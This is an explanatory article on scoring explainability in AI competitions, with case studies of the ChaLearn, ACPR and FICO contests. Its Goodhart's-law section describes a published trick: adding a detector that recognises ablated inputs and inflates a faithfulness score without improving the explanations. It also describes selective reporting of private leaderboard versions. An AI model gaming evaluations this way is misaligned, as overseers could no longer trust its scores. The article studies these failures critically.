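# Scoring explainability and other contested AI properties in competitions and prizes

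## Why explainability has no single score

Explainability is the degree to which people can get a correct and usable account of why an AI system behaves as it does. Many researchers use "interpretability" to mean the same thing. Most current systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read reasons directly from those numbers. A bank's model may reject a loan application without anyone at the bank knowing which facts about the applicant led to the rejection. Researchers have developed many explanation methods. Some highlight the words or figures in the input that mattered most, some generate a reason in ordinary language, and others trace the computation inside the network.

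Between 2017 and 2026, companies, public bodies and research groups ran competitions, prizes and shared tasks (contests in which research teams all work on one problem with the same data) that rewarded explainability. Each needed a measure to rank its entries, but the research literature had not agreed on one. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) reported little consensus on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for explaining language models, found no consensus on measurement either. Organisers have therefore scored proxies, which are measurable quantities used in place of the property they care about, as schools use exam marks in place of learning.

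### What a competition asks of a measure

A scientist comparing explanation methods can publish five measurements and let readers weigh them, but an organiser with one first prize has to rank the entries, and the ranking should reflect their quality. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) hold in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a clear win on a benchmark should give people good reason to believe the winner is better at the task.

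Organisers also have to fix the measure before the entries arrive. Entrants need to know what they are working towards, and an organiser who chooses a formula after seeing the results is in effect choosing the winner. But entrants may submit kinds of explanation that nobody anticipated. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that is simple because it uses few input features with one that is simple because it refers to a few typical examples. Counting features can rank two feature-based models, but it can't rank an example-based model against them.

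A measure of explainability should give the same result when someone repeats it, a property measurement theorists call reliability. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes test-retest reliability, where the same thing gets the same score at different times, from inter-rater reliability, where different judges agree about the same thing. It describes a respected New York teacher whom a statistical model rated at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, and a prize based on such a score would depend largely on chance.

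Even a simple experiment with human subjects takes time, money and often the approval of an ethics board, as Doshi-Velez and Kim point out. An experiment with doctors or loan officers costs more because their time is more expensive. A contest multiplies this cost by the number of entries. If entrants expect a score within minutes of each submission, only a computer program can supply it.

Finally, the measure has to work even when people are trying to raise their scores on it. Anyone who publishes a method hopes it will score well, but a competition pays for the score, so entrants will find whatever raises it, including things the organisers never meant to reward.

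These demands are hard to meet together. A study in which real users do real work comes closest to measuring what people want from explanations, but it is the slowest and most expensive option, and its results vary between groups of users. A scoring program is cheap and gives the same result every time, but entrants can run it thousands of times before submitting and tune their entries to its quirks.

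### Several aims under one word

Organisers who want to score explainability must decide what to measure, whatever their budget. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers wanted interpretable models for reasons that only partly overlap. Their aims included finding grounds for trusting a model, getting clues about cause and effect, making sure a model would still work when conditions changed, informing a human who makes the final decision, and letting outsiders check that a model's decisions are fair. Lipton concluded that "interpretability" refers to several distinct ideas and that any claim about it should define the term.

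One of his examples, from earlier medical work, shows how specific an aim can be. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, the asthma patients would have lost the treatment that kept them alive. A helpful explanation here has to show a general pattern in the model to someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma.

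A rejected loan applicant needs an explanation that helps them contest the decision. According to Lipton, such an explanation should make claims that someone could show to be false, and should come with a way to change the decision if they are. The developer of the loan model may want to find a programming error, while an auditor may want to know whether the model treats two groups of applicants differently. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that such needs vary with whether the user asks about one decision or the whole model, how much the user already knows, and how long the user can spend. A nurse at a bedside has seconds or minutes, while a scientist with a large dataset may have days.

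Any formula for scoring explainability is also likely to have problems. Lipton observes that people ask for interpretability when the quantity a model optimises fails to capture what they want from it in use. For example, a company can optimise a hiring model for productivity, but it cannot easily write ethics and legality into the same function. Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for interpretability to incompleteness in the way people have formalised the problem. If someone could write down exactly what was missing, they could often test for it directly and would have less use for an explanation. An organiser can still test whether an explanation helps a given person with a given task, but has to choose the person and the task.

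### True accounts and convincing accounts

An explanation can also fail without its readers noticing. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on systems that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. In one common design, a developer trains a separate component on explanations written by people, and that component then produces a fluent reason for each of the main model's decisions. Nothing in this design guarantees that the reason is related to the decision.

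Their main worry concerns courts. Suppose a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because the judge relies on a false account and has no sign that it is wrong.

Contest organisers usually cannot score explanations of a neural network against ground truth, a correct answer that they know independently of the entry. They can do this in image recognition because they have the correct answers. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they reject answer keys written by human annotators. Such a key records how a person would have reached the decision, but a model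 may have reached it differently, or reached the wrong one. A method that accurately reports a model's bad reasoning would lose marks against the key.

Showing that explanations improve people's work is enough for some purposes, but it is not evidence that the explanations are faithful to what influenced the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights words in a text. When the model is right, the system highlights random content words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, so they make better decisions, even though every highlight is a false claim about what influenced the model.

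Complete faithfulness is probably out of reach. An explanation that is simpler than the model leaves something out, so for some inputs it will diverge from what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which suits a competition because it has to rank entries. But they left the exact criteria as an open challenge. They also expected the degree to differ between tasks and even between regions of one model's inputs, so an average over a single test set can hide these differences.

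An organiser would not want to score faithfulness alone either. Madsen and colleagues mention that a model could be explained by printing all of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. This explanation would leave nothing out, but it would help almost nobody. They say that more abstract explanations tend to be easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less faithfully.

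### Faithfulness tests, comprehension tests and ratings

The proxies that competitions have used fall mostly into three families, which differ in what the scorer compares the explanation with.

A faithfulness test compares an explanation with the model it describes. The usual tool is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of an input or model to see how the output changes. If an explanation attributes a decision to three words, deleting those words should alter the decision more than deleting three others. To test whether a circuit, a subset of the network's components, carries out a particular behaviour, researchers can disable everything else and see whether the behaviour remains. Organisers can also create the missing ground truth by deliberately training a behaviour into a model, known as a planted fault. They then know what a good explanation of that behaviour should reveal,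 but they have no such answer for most of the rest of the model.

Comprehension tests score an explanation by what readers can do after seeing it. In forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim describe, a person gets an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what change to the input would produce a different one. Simulatability here means how well a reader given the explanation can predict the model's output. (Lipton used the word more strictly, for a model whose whole calculation a person could work through by hand in reasonable time.) Unlike opinions, the answers to these tests can be checked. But *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) considers an explainer that outputs a full stop for every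 positive prediction and a comma for every negative one. A reader who learned this code could predict every output without understanding anything about the model.

A human rating is a judge's score for an explanation on stated criteria, such as clarity or usefulness. A rubric is the published list of those criteria and their weights. Ratings work for explanations of any form, including forms that nobody foresaw. They mainly capture plausibility, unless the judges can independently check the explanation against the model.

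Doshi-Velez and Kim classify evaluations another way, by who takes part and how realistic the task is. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on real tasks. For example, loan officers might use the explanations while handling actual applications, and the experimenter would count the errors they catch. The comparison should include explanations written by human colleagues, because a machine's explanation may help, but less than a colleague's would. In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simplified task, such as forward simulation or choosing the better of two explanations. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people, and a program computes a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of rules in a model.

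Each level can include measures from more than one family, since a loan officer can give a rating or take a comprehension test. The levels also depend on one another. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a computed stand-in most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it, but they left open which stand-ins suit which applications. They imagined answering that question with a large grid that records how each method performs on each real task, and they conceded that it would be expensive because every cell needs an experiment in a real application. Madsen and colleagues found that researchers on language models rarely run application-grounded evaluations. They recommend using the two cheaper levels together, because an explanation's usefulness to people and its accuracy about the model must be checked separately.

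### An invented example with three explanations

Suppose a bank's model approves or rejects loans, and three teams submit explanations of it. Explanation A is a long table of weights with notes on how they interact. Explanation B is a short list of if-then rules. Explanation C is a well-written paragraph about income and repayment history. The organisers run one test from each family. To test faithfulness, they change details of applications and record how often the model's output changes as the explanation implies (later sections give the formulas that real contests used). To test comprehension, they ask readers to predict the model's decisions. Then they collect ratings. All figures are invented.

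| Explanation | Faithfulness (0 to 1) | Model outputs that readers predict | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, table of weights | 0.95 | 60% | 3.0 |
| B, short rules | 0.75 | 82% | 3.6 |
| C, fluent paragraph | 0.50 | 58% | 4.5 |

Each explanation scores highest in one column. A jury's ratings would put the entries in exactly the reverse order of an ablation test for faithfulness, but this doesn't mean that anyone has made a mistake. A developer hunting for an error should prefer A, and a branch employee who has to tell customers what to expect should prefer B. C, a friendly paragraph, pleases its readers most and seems most suitable for applicants, but an applicant who followed its advice would often find that the model did not respond as C implied. The organisers could merge the columns into one number, but their choice of weights would then decide who won.

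The middle column also shows how much a single percentage leaves out. If the model approves 60% of applicants, a reader who answers "approved" every time scores 60% without any explanation, the same as A. The two-point gap between A and C may also be noise. With 500 independent answers for each explanation, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points, so a second run could easily reverse the order. The organisers would have to pay for roughly 4,800 answers per explanation for the gap to equal two standard errors, so reliability depends partly on their budget.

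### Construct validity

Collecting more answers would not show the organisers whether predicting the model's decisions is the right thing to test. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. If a thousand judges consistently reward fluent prose, their scores will agree closely but reflect fluency.

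Social scientists have dealt with such problems for decades, because they study things like political ideology and social class, which no instrument reads directly. They call these things constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property its users want to measure. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is never a yes-or-no matter, and they break it into seven aspects, each of which supplies a different kind of evidence. Face validity is how reasonable the scores look, and content validity is how well the measure covers the relevant parts of the construct and leaves out the rest. Convergent validity is how well the measure agrees with other validated measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity is how well it avoids measuring something else by accident. Predictive validity is how well the scores predict related facts, and hypothesis validity is how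 well they support what researchers already believe about the construct. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the scores.

In the loan example, the rating and the faithfulness score disagree. An organiser could test whether C's rating depends on anything besides its prose by having judges rate an equally polished paragraph that is false throughout. Agreement between the measures would not prove them valid. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two measures can agree because they share a flaw, as when scores for the risk of reoffending all count arrests instead of crimes.

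Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same tradition to evaluating generative AI and divide the work into four levels. The first is the background concept, the broad and often disputed set of meanings that people attach to a word. Researchers narrow this to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that connects it to things one can observe. They then build measurement instruments from the definition, such as annotation guidelines and scoring rules, and use them to produce measurements. In the example, "explainability" is the background concept. "How well bank staff can predict the model's decisions" would be a systematised concept, the questionnaire and its scoring rule are the instrument, and 82% is a measurement.

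The division helps because it separates conceptual disagreements from operational ones. Applicants and regulators can have a say in the conceptual question of whether staff predictions are what matters. Whether 500 answers were enough, or the sample of applications was too easy, is an operational question. Wallach and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers often appear to jump straight from the background concept to an instrument, so nobody can tell exactly what it measures. Jacobs and Wallach see a similar confusion in the dispute over fairness in risk scores for criminal defendants, where the parties defended rival formulas while disagreeing about what fairness requires. An organiser who announces a formula for explainability has also taken a position on the conceptual question, perhaps without noticing.

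Wallach and colleagues also argue that abstract concepts have no universally agreed labels against which to check a measurement, so the case for its validity has to rest on several kinds of indirect evidence. They add that this evidence is specific to a context. A test that works for bank staff may fail for applicants, so a competition organiser who borrows a measure from an earlier study has to make the case for its validity again.

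### Goodhart's law

A competition inevitably changes a measure's context by attaching a reward to it. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Jacobs and Wallach describe this happening with scores for teachers. School districts tied jobs and resources to estimates based on pupils' test results, and in response teachers taught to the test and schools manipulated their scores.

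Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The simplest, which they call regressional, needs no bad faith. Write the measured score as $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $G$ is the quality one cares about and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Whoever picks the entry with the highest $M$ picks partly for high quality and partly for lucky noise. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$, then the expected quality of an entry that scores $m$ is

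$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\, m.$$

If scoring errors vary as much as the entries' true quality, half of a winner's apparent lead over the average entry is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this effect occurs with any inexact measure.

Entrants can enlarge it. Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote between the answers of two unnamed language models. They found that the organisers had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result, and they counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to one release. If 27 equally good versions differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the best of them would on average score about two standard deviations above its true level. (Many of the authors work at Cohere, a company that had entered its own models and believed that the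 Arena showed them to users too seldom. They disclose this, and they also ran private versions themselves to estimate the gain.)

The other mechanisms involve more than luck. In the extremal kind, the score's usual relationship with the goal no longer holds once the score is pushed very high. Among explanations that people normally write, shorter ones may be easier to follow, but a contest that rewarded brevity without limit would end with one-word entries. In the causal kind, someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher changes the grades. The adversarial kind involves other people with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant give the possibly apocryphal example of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes.

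Hsia and colleagues showed how much an entrant could inflate the score on a faithfulness test. They used a model that classifies movie reviews and a standard score called comprehensiveness, which is roughly the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are deleted. Reviews with words missing look different from ordinary reviews, so the researchers added a detector that recognises them. The system answers as the original model would unless the detector flags a review as having words removed, in which case it reports zero confidence in the original prediction. For one highlighting method, this raised the score from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlights on ordinary reviews stayed the same. Even randomly chosen highlights scored 0.65 with this trick, while the best genuine method scored 0.38 without it.

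The damage from such optimisation depends on the measure. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often large gaps between measure and goal occur, and that frequent extreme gaps make the law more likely to hold. The detector seems to fit the weak form, since the explanations became no worse, but ratings could lead to the strong form. Lipton warned in 2016 that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy subjective demands might, deliberately or not, end up with explanations that are misleading but plausible.

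Entry rules help with part of this. Singh and colleagues propose that a leaderboard publish every score, forbid entrants from withdrawing any, and cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. These rules limit what entrants can gain by picking the luckiest of many attempts. They would not stop the detector, which needs only one submission. To catch it, an organiser would have to read the submitted code or change the test.

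## Expert juries in the 2017 ChaLearn contest and a French regulator's 2021 contest

In early 2017 ChaLearn, a non-profit that organises machine-learning competitions, ran a contest in which a program scored the entrants' predictions and a jury scored their explanations. Each entry had to predict, from a short video of someone talking to a camera, whether people would invite that person to a job interview. Escalante, Kaya and colleagues (2018), who include organisers and members of both teams that finished the contest, describe it in *Explaining First Impressions*. They write that nobody should use such work to build a system that turns people away because of their faces. They wanted to find out why human assessors, who may be biased, prefer some candidates to others.

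### Predicting interview invitations

The contest used 10,000 clips, averaging about 15 seconds, from more than 3,000 YouTube videos. The people in them had not applied for any job, so the organisers had to create the answers. They paid about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to compare clips in pairs. For each pair, a worker chose which person they would rather invite to an interview. The worker also chose which person seemed friendlier, better organised and so on, to cover the five traits of a standard personality model (openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and the opposite of neuroticism). The organisers fitted a statistical model to 321,684 of these pairs to give each clip a score between 0 and 1 for each trait and for the interview.

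In the first stage, teams predicted the interview scores of clips they had not seen before. The journal version of the report, by Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, in *Modeling, Recognizing, and Explaining Apparent Personality From Videos*, gives the accuracy formula as

$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |t_i - p_i|,$$

where $N$ is the number of test clips, $t_i$ is the score that the workers' choices gave clip $i$, and $p_i$ is the team's prediction. An entry whose predictions are off by 0.1 on average scores 0.9. (The 2018 version prints the formula with an extra divisor, which does not fit the published results.)

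Seventy-two participants registered and four submitted valid entries. BU-NKU, a team from two Turkish universities, got the best result, 0.9209. Predicting the average score for every clip would have got 0.8817, higher than the fourth-placed team's 0.8721. Most of the true scores were close to the average, so under the contest's formula a good model could score only a little higher than this constant prediction. When Escalante and colleagues turned the task into a yes-or-no question, a version of the winning system was right for 77.1% of the test clips, compared with about half for random guessing.

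### The jury's five questions

In the second stage, teams had to write a text that explained the recommendation for each clip. They could add an image for each clip and a video about their method. One entrant, heysky (2017), wrote on the contest's forum in *More explanation for explanability challenge?* that this stage was the first of its kind and that it was still unclear what to do and what to submit. The organisers answered with a list of files and some sample code.

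The rules in ChaLearn's *2017 Looking at People CVPR/IJCNN Coopetition* (2017) set five criteria, each scored from 0 to 5. Jurors scored clarity, explainability and soundness for each clip, then model interpretability and creativity once for the whole entry.

Jurors had limited time, so they saw only a small sample of clips. For the validation round, a rehearsal before the final test, the organisers sorted the clips into ten groups with similar scores and took the most central clip from each. For the final test, teams had to explain every test clip and the jury marked a varied subset, which made it harder for teams to polish only the explanations that jurors would read. The jury looked at one submission per team in each round, and a separate juror was available to break ties.

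Two teams finished: BU-NKU and TUD, a team from Delft University of Technology. ChaLearn published these averages:

| Criterion | What the jurors had to judge | BU-NKU | TUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether the text is understandable and in proper English | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Explainability | Whether it gives relevant explanations of the hiring decision | 3.58 | 3.23 |
| Soundness | Whether it is rational and seems scientific | 3.40 | 3.43 |
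| Model interpretability | Whether it helps to understand how the model works | 3.83 | 2.40 |
| Creativity | How original it is | 2.67 | 3.40 |
| Mean | | 3.56 | 3.16 |

The organisers declared a tie for first place, although the means were 0.40 apart and the rules provided for a tiebreaker. Escalante and colleagues call the two results comparable and give no further explanation. The mean weights every criterion equally, so good English counts for as much as insight into the model. Without the clarity and model interpretability criteria, TUD would have led by 3.35 to 3.22.

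ChaLearn promised a jury of experts in psychology, recruitment, machine learning and computer vision. The fifteen people on its *Challenge Jury* page are mostly computer-vision researchers. One is a professor of psychology, and the page describes none of them as a recruiter. Seven of the fifteen also co-wrote the organisers' report.

### Explanations that seem scientific

The full soundness question was whether the explanations were rational and, in particular, whether they seemed scientific or related to behavioural cues that psychologists commonly use. A juror needs to know some psychology to answer this but nothing about the model, so the question tests plausibility. The two entries show what such a test can miss.

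BU-NKU's predictions came from a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, which used features of the face, the voice and the background. To explain the predictions, the team trained another decision tree, which took the forest's five trait scores, reduced each to high or low, and predicted whether the workers had given the person an above-average interview score. A program then turned the path through this tree into sentences. One woman, for example, was invited "due to her high apparent agreeableness and non-neuroticism impression".

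Such a sentence accurately describes the tree. But the interview scores that won the first stage came from the forest, and the team had trained the tree to match the workers' verdicts rather than the forest's predictions. The sentence also doesn't explain why the woman seemed agreeable, apart from a note that the impression came mainly from her face. In another example, the text adds that a rejected woman's combination of traits probably "does not leave a genuine impression for job candidacy". This remark only puts a pattern of high and low scores into words, though it sounds like a psychologist's assessment.

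BU-NKU's tree relied first on agreeableness. In earlier work with the same kind of labels, several of the organisers had fitted a linear formula that predicted the interview score from the traits, and conscientiousness mattered most in it. Each result may be right about its own model, but a juror who asks only whether an explanation is rational could accept either explanation for either model.

TUD chose a simpler model to trace each prediction back to its inputs. It measured facial movements, the difficulty of the person's language and word count, and combined them with linear formulas. Its texts listed the measurements, compared them with those of other people, and showed whether the most influential ones raised or lowered the score. One text reported that a person had spoken 47 words, more than 62% of the people in the training clips had, and that more words usually led to a higher assessment.

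These statements came from the model that made the predictions, so they were probably more faithful than BU-NKU's. The jury nevertheless gave TUD 2.40 for model interpretability, against 3.83 for BU-NKU. The jurors may have had good reason, since TUD's texts were long and a list of measurements is hard to take in. But without a check against the models, their marks can't show whether BU-NKU's texts helped them understand the model or only made them feel that they understood it. TUD's model also had little predictive skill to explain, since its accuracy was 0.8877 and guessing the average every time scored 0.8817.

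The organisers' analysis of bias is the best reason to doubt the soundness question. In the workers' labels, 56.0% of women but 49.5% of men had above-average interview scores. The figure was 53.9% for people whom annotators classed as Caucasian and 44.4% for those they classed as African-American. Escalante and colleagues found that BU-NKU's system had picked up the workers' tendency to favour younger women and older men. A recruiter would learn this from a good account of the system, and the organisers had hoped that explanations would expose biased judgements. But the published examples of BU-NKU's texts mention only traits, faces and voices. An explanation such as "she was invited partly because she is young" could easily have lost marks for soundness, because it doesn't sound scientific.

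### Sealed credit models in the ACPR Tech Sprint

The ACPR, the French supervisor of banks and insurers, also used a jury in its Tech Sprint of June and July 2021, but this time the organisers chose the models that the teams had to explain. Four banks spent about six months with the regulator preparing models that predict which customers will fail to repay a loan (Dupont, 2022, *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence*). The regulator wanted to learn how to audit such systems, so it sealed them in four "black boxes", A to D. Teams could submit a customer's details and get back the estimated probability of default, but they could not see the models or their training data. The banks supplied realistic, anonymised customer records for the queries.

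The boxes held nine models. Box A had three that used 7 facts about a customer, and box B had three that used 63. Box C had a single random forest with 322 inputs. The two models in box D used 8 inputs and predicted whether a person would appear in a register of credit risks kept by the French central bank, which was slightly different from what the other models predicted.

There were two sessions of two days each, with about a dozen teams presenting in each session. On the second day every team had five minutes in front of a jury of executives from the central bank and the ACPR. Teams could present as they liked, and one of them staged a short play. In each session the jury rewarded three teams on four criteria:

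- technical achievements
- methodological and scientific innovation
- the quality of the presentation
- the contribution to regulatory and business issues, such as helping credit experts interpret a decision.

The organisers revealed what the boxes contained only after the last presentation. Box B held a hidden puzzle: two random forests that differed only in their training data. For one of them, B3, the organisers had added extra examples of customers who defaulted without any earlier banking incident. This should make the model give less weight to past incidents, and a careful comparison of the two models could have revealed the difference. Dupont reports that the puzzle was too difficult for the time available. Teams also found it extremely hard to work out what type of model a box contained, and they rarely attempted the bonus question about fairness.

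So the organisers had correct answers to at least some questions about the models, which is unusual for explainability. But none of the four criteria gave marks for getting those answers right. A team could win with an elegant method and a good talk even if it explained box B wrongly, and finding the extra defaults earned no specific marks. The organisers could have kept the jury and added a few marks for facts about the boxes. Later contests scored entries directly against planted faults. Dupont writes that teams which combined data science, engineering and visualisation gave the most complete and accurate explanations, but he gives no measure of accuracy.

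The regulator learned from the contest that random forests, which are fairly simple models, were sometimes as hard to explain from outside as much more complex ones. The difficulty came mainly from the number of inputs.

### Four levels of explanation for different audiences

A year before the contest, the ACPR proposed a scale with four levels of explanation. Observation, the lowest level, describes what a system is for and how its outputs vary with its inputs. An outsider can learn this by watching the system or reading an information sheet. Justification gives the reason for a result, for instance by saying what would have changed it. Approximation describes how the system works, using explanation methods and an analysis of its structure. Replication, the highest level, demonstrates that the system works correctly. It requires someone to go through the source code line by line, along with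 all the data and the model's parameters.

The right level of explanation depends on the audience, so the ACPR expects that a customer and an auditor may need different levels for the same model. In the contest, the sealed boxes made the fourth level impossible because nobody could read the code.

The regulator drew more detailed lessons about audience from the teams' work. Researchers who study how people take in explanations usually recommend showing three to five ideas at a time, so many teams grouped the model's inputs, for example into finances, personal circumstances and account history. Some invented typical customers and explained how the model treated each one. Dupont notes that this is easy to picture but less faithful, because the model may treat real customers differently if they are unlike any of the invented ones.

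Teams disagreed about which facts a customer should see. Some emphasised things a customer can change, such as the size of the loan. Others replied that a bank that rejects someone partly because of their age should tell them so, even though they cannot change it. Both groups had to convince the same executives, who, as supervisors, may have been good judges of what an auditor needs. But the executives were neither loan applicants nor branch staff, so they had to imagine what those readers need.

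### Agreement between judges

Organisers can test a jury's inter-rater reliability by having several judges mark the same explanations independently and measuring how far they agree. The obvious measure, the percentage of cases in which they give the same mark, can be misleading. Suppose two judges each accept or reject 20 explanations, with these invented results:

| | Judge 2 accepts | Judge 2 rejects |
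|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 accepts | 12 | 3 |
| Judge 1 rejects | 3 | 2 |

They agree on 14 of the 20, or 70%. But each judge accepts 75% of the explanations, so they would often agree even if they decided at random. The chance that both accept is 0.75 × 0.75, the chance that both reject is 0.25 × 0.25, and together these come to 62.5%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

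$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.625}{1 - 0.625} = 0.20.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these judges agree rather poorly.

Marks from 0 to 5 need a different treatment, because a 3 and a 4 are closer than a 0 and a 5. Weighted versions of kappa count large disagreements more heavily. Another option is the intraclass correlation, which in its simplest form is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the entries. This is the ratio $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ from the formula for a winner's expected quality, with the judges' disagreement as the noise. Adding judges helps. If the ratio is $\rho$ for one judge and the judges err independently, the average of $k$ judges has a ratio of

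$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.4$, three judges reach about 0.67 and six reach 0.80.

It also matters which judges mark which entries. If one judge always gives a point less than another, the two never agree exactly, but they rank the entries in the same order. This does no harm if both judges mark every entry. If the strict judge marks one team and the generous judge marks the other, the second team gets a one-point advantage unrelated to the quality of its entry.

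Neither contest published a figure for agreement among its jurors. ChaLearn gave only the average mark for each criterion, without individual marks or the number of jurors, so readers cannot tell whether BU-NKU's lead of 0.40 was due to chance. If five jurors had marked each team independently and their marks had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.63, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Dupont names the Tech Sprint's criteria but reports no marks.

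ChaLearn's organisers did measure agreement for the labels. They asked twelve people to judge the same 100 pairs of clips and calculated the entropy of their choices, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the choices are evenly spread. The average ranged from 0.72 for conscientiousness, the entropy of an 80–20 split between two answers, to 0.85 for openness. People agreed more than chance would predict, but far from completely, on questions as simple as which of two people seems more organised. The jury's questions were harder, and there is no reason to assume that its members agreed more.

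### What a jury can do that a formula can't

Still, it's hard to see how either contest could have ranked its entries without human judges. ChaLearn had to compare a short paragraph about personality with a long report on facial movements and word counts. The ACPR received rankings of inputs, lists of rules, invented customers, interactive charts and a play. Any format narrow enough to be scored by a formula would have excluded some of these ideas.

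Jurors can also give credit for points that the organisers had not thought of. A formula written before the Tech Sprint might well have rewarded explanations for listing facts that customers can change, and so penalised the teams who argued that a bank must disclose the role of age, which is one of the more useful points in the report. Some teams noticed that the models behaved oddly for implausible customers, such as a 50-year-old student. A supervisor can see why this matters, but a program that tests explanations only on typical customers would miss it. Other organisers have recruited physicians as judges for the same kind of expert judgement.

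An executive can't check in five minutes whether an explanation accurately describes the model. Time also limits how much a jury can cover. ChaLearn's jury read two teams' explanations for a sample of the clips. To judge all 72 registered participants, it would have needed 36 times as many hours or a much smaller sample from each.

Some of these problems are easy to fix. Organisers can give every judge the same entries, publish the individual marks, and mark presentation separately from content. They can also let jurors query the model, so that a juror who reads that income decided a case can change the income and see whether the output changes. It is harder for a jury to stand in for the people the explanations are meant for. Neither jury had to make a hiring or lending decision with the explanations it marked, and Escalante and colleagues concluded from their own contest that evaluating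 explainability requires studies with users.

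## A timed reading test in the 2018 FICO challenge

In 2018, FICO, the company behind the most widely used consumer credit score in the United States, ran a contest for explanations of credit models. Data scientists read each explanation and, instead of rating it, used it to try to predict the model's output. An entry scored higher if they were right and quick.

FICO announced its Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with Google and five universities on 7 December 2017, according to Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google*. Entries were due by the end of August 2018. Jari Koister, a vice president at FICO, explained the commercial motive in BigDATAwire's *Opening Up Black Boxes with Explainable AI* (2018). He said a large European bank had considered using a neural network to detect fraud but decided against it. No regulation prohibited it, but the bank's staff felt they needed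 to know why the system flagged something as fraud.

### Loan data with little accuracy to gain

FICO released real, anonymised applications for home equity lines of credit, which let people borrow against the share of their home's value that they own. Applicants had asked for $5,000 to $150,000. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), which reuses the data, reports 10,459 applications with 23 features each. The features came from credit bureau records and included the age of the applicant's oldest account and the number of accounts with on-time payments. Entrants had to predict whether an applicant would fall 90 days or more behind on payments at least once in two years.

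Teams had to explain both the model as a whole and its individual predictions. FICO also asked that some features affect the predicted risk in only one direction. For instance, having more accounts in good standing should never make an applicant look riskier.

The outcome was hard to predict. In *FICO-HELOC-cleaned*, the copy of the data that Feurer (2023) published, always guessing the more common outcome would be right for 52% of applicants. The Duke University entrants later compared many kinds of model on the same prepared features in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021). Accuracy ranged only from 69.7%, for a random forest, to 73.8%, for their own model. A team could therefore choose a simple model and lose very little accuracy, and the explanations were likely to decide the contest.

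### What FICO disclosed about the test

According to the original call, which Feurer's page reproduces, the teams' explanations would be "qualitatively evaluated by data scientists at FICO". *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) quotes a different instruction, under which data scientists would use the explanation and their own judgement to make predictions for selected test cases. When FICO announced the winners, it said that the first prize went to the highest score in an empirical evaluation. The evaluation considered how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but did not see the model's prediction, and how long that person took to go through them.

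*AI Explainability 360* (2021), a paper from the winner, IBM, on its set of explanation tools, cites a presentation by FICO and reports that accuracy counted for 70% of the score and time for 30%. It also reports that FICO did not disclose the scores of any entry. FICO's announcement does not give the number of readers, the number of applicants they judged or how seconds were converted to points, and it does not mention a control group that worked without explanations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether IBM won by a wide margin or by chance.

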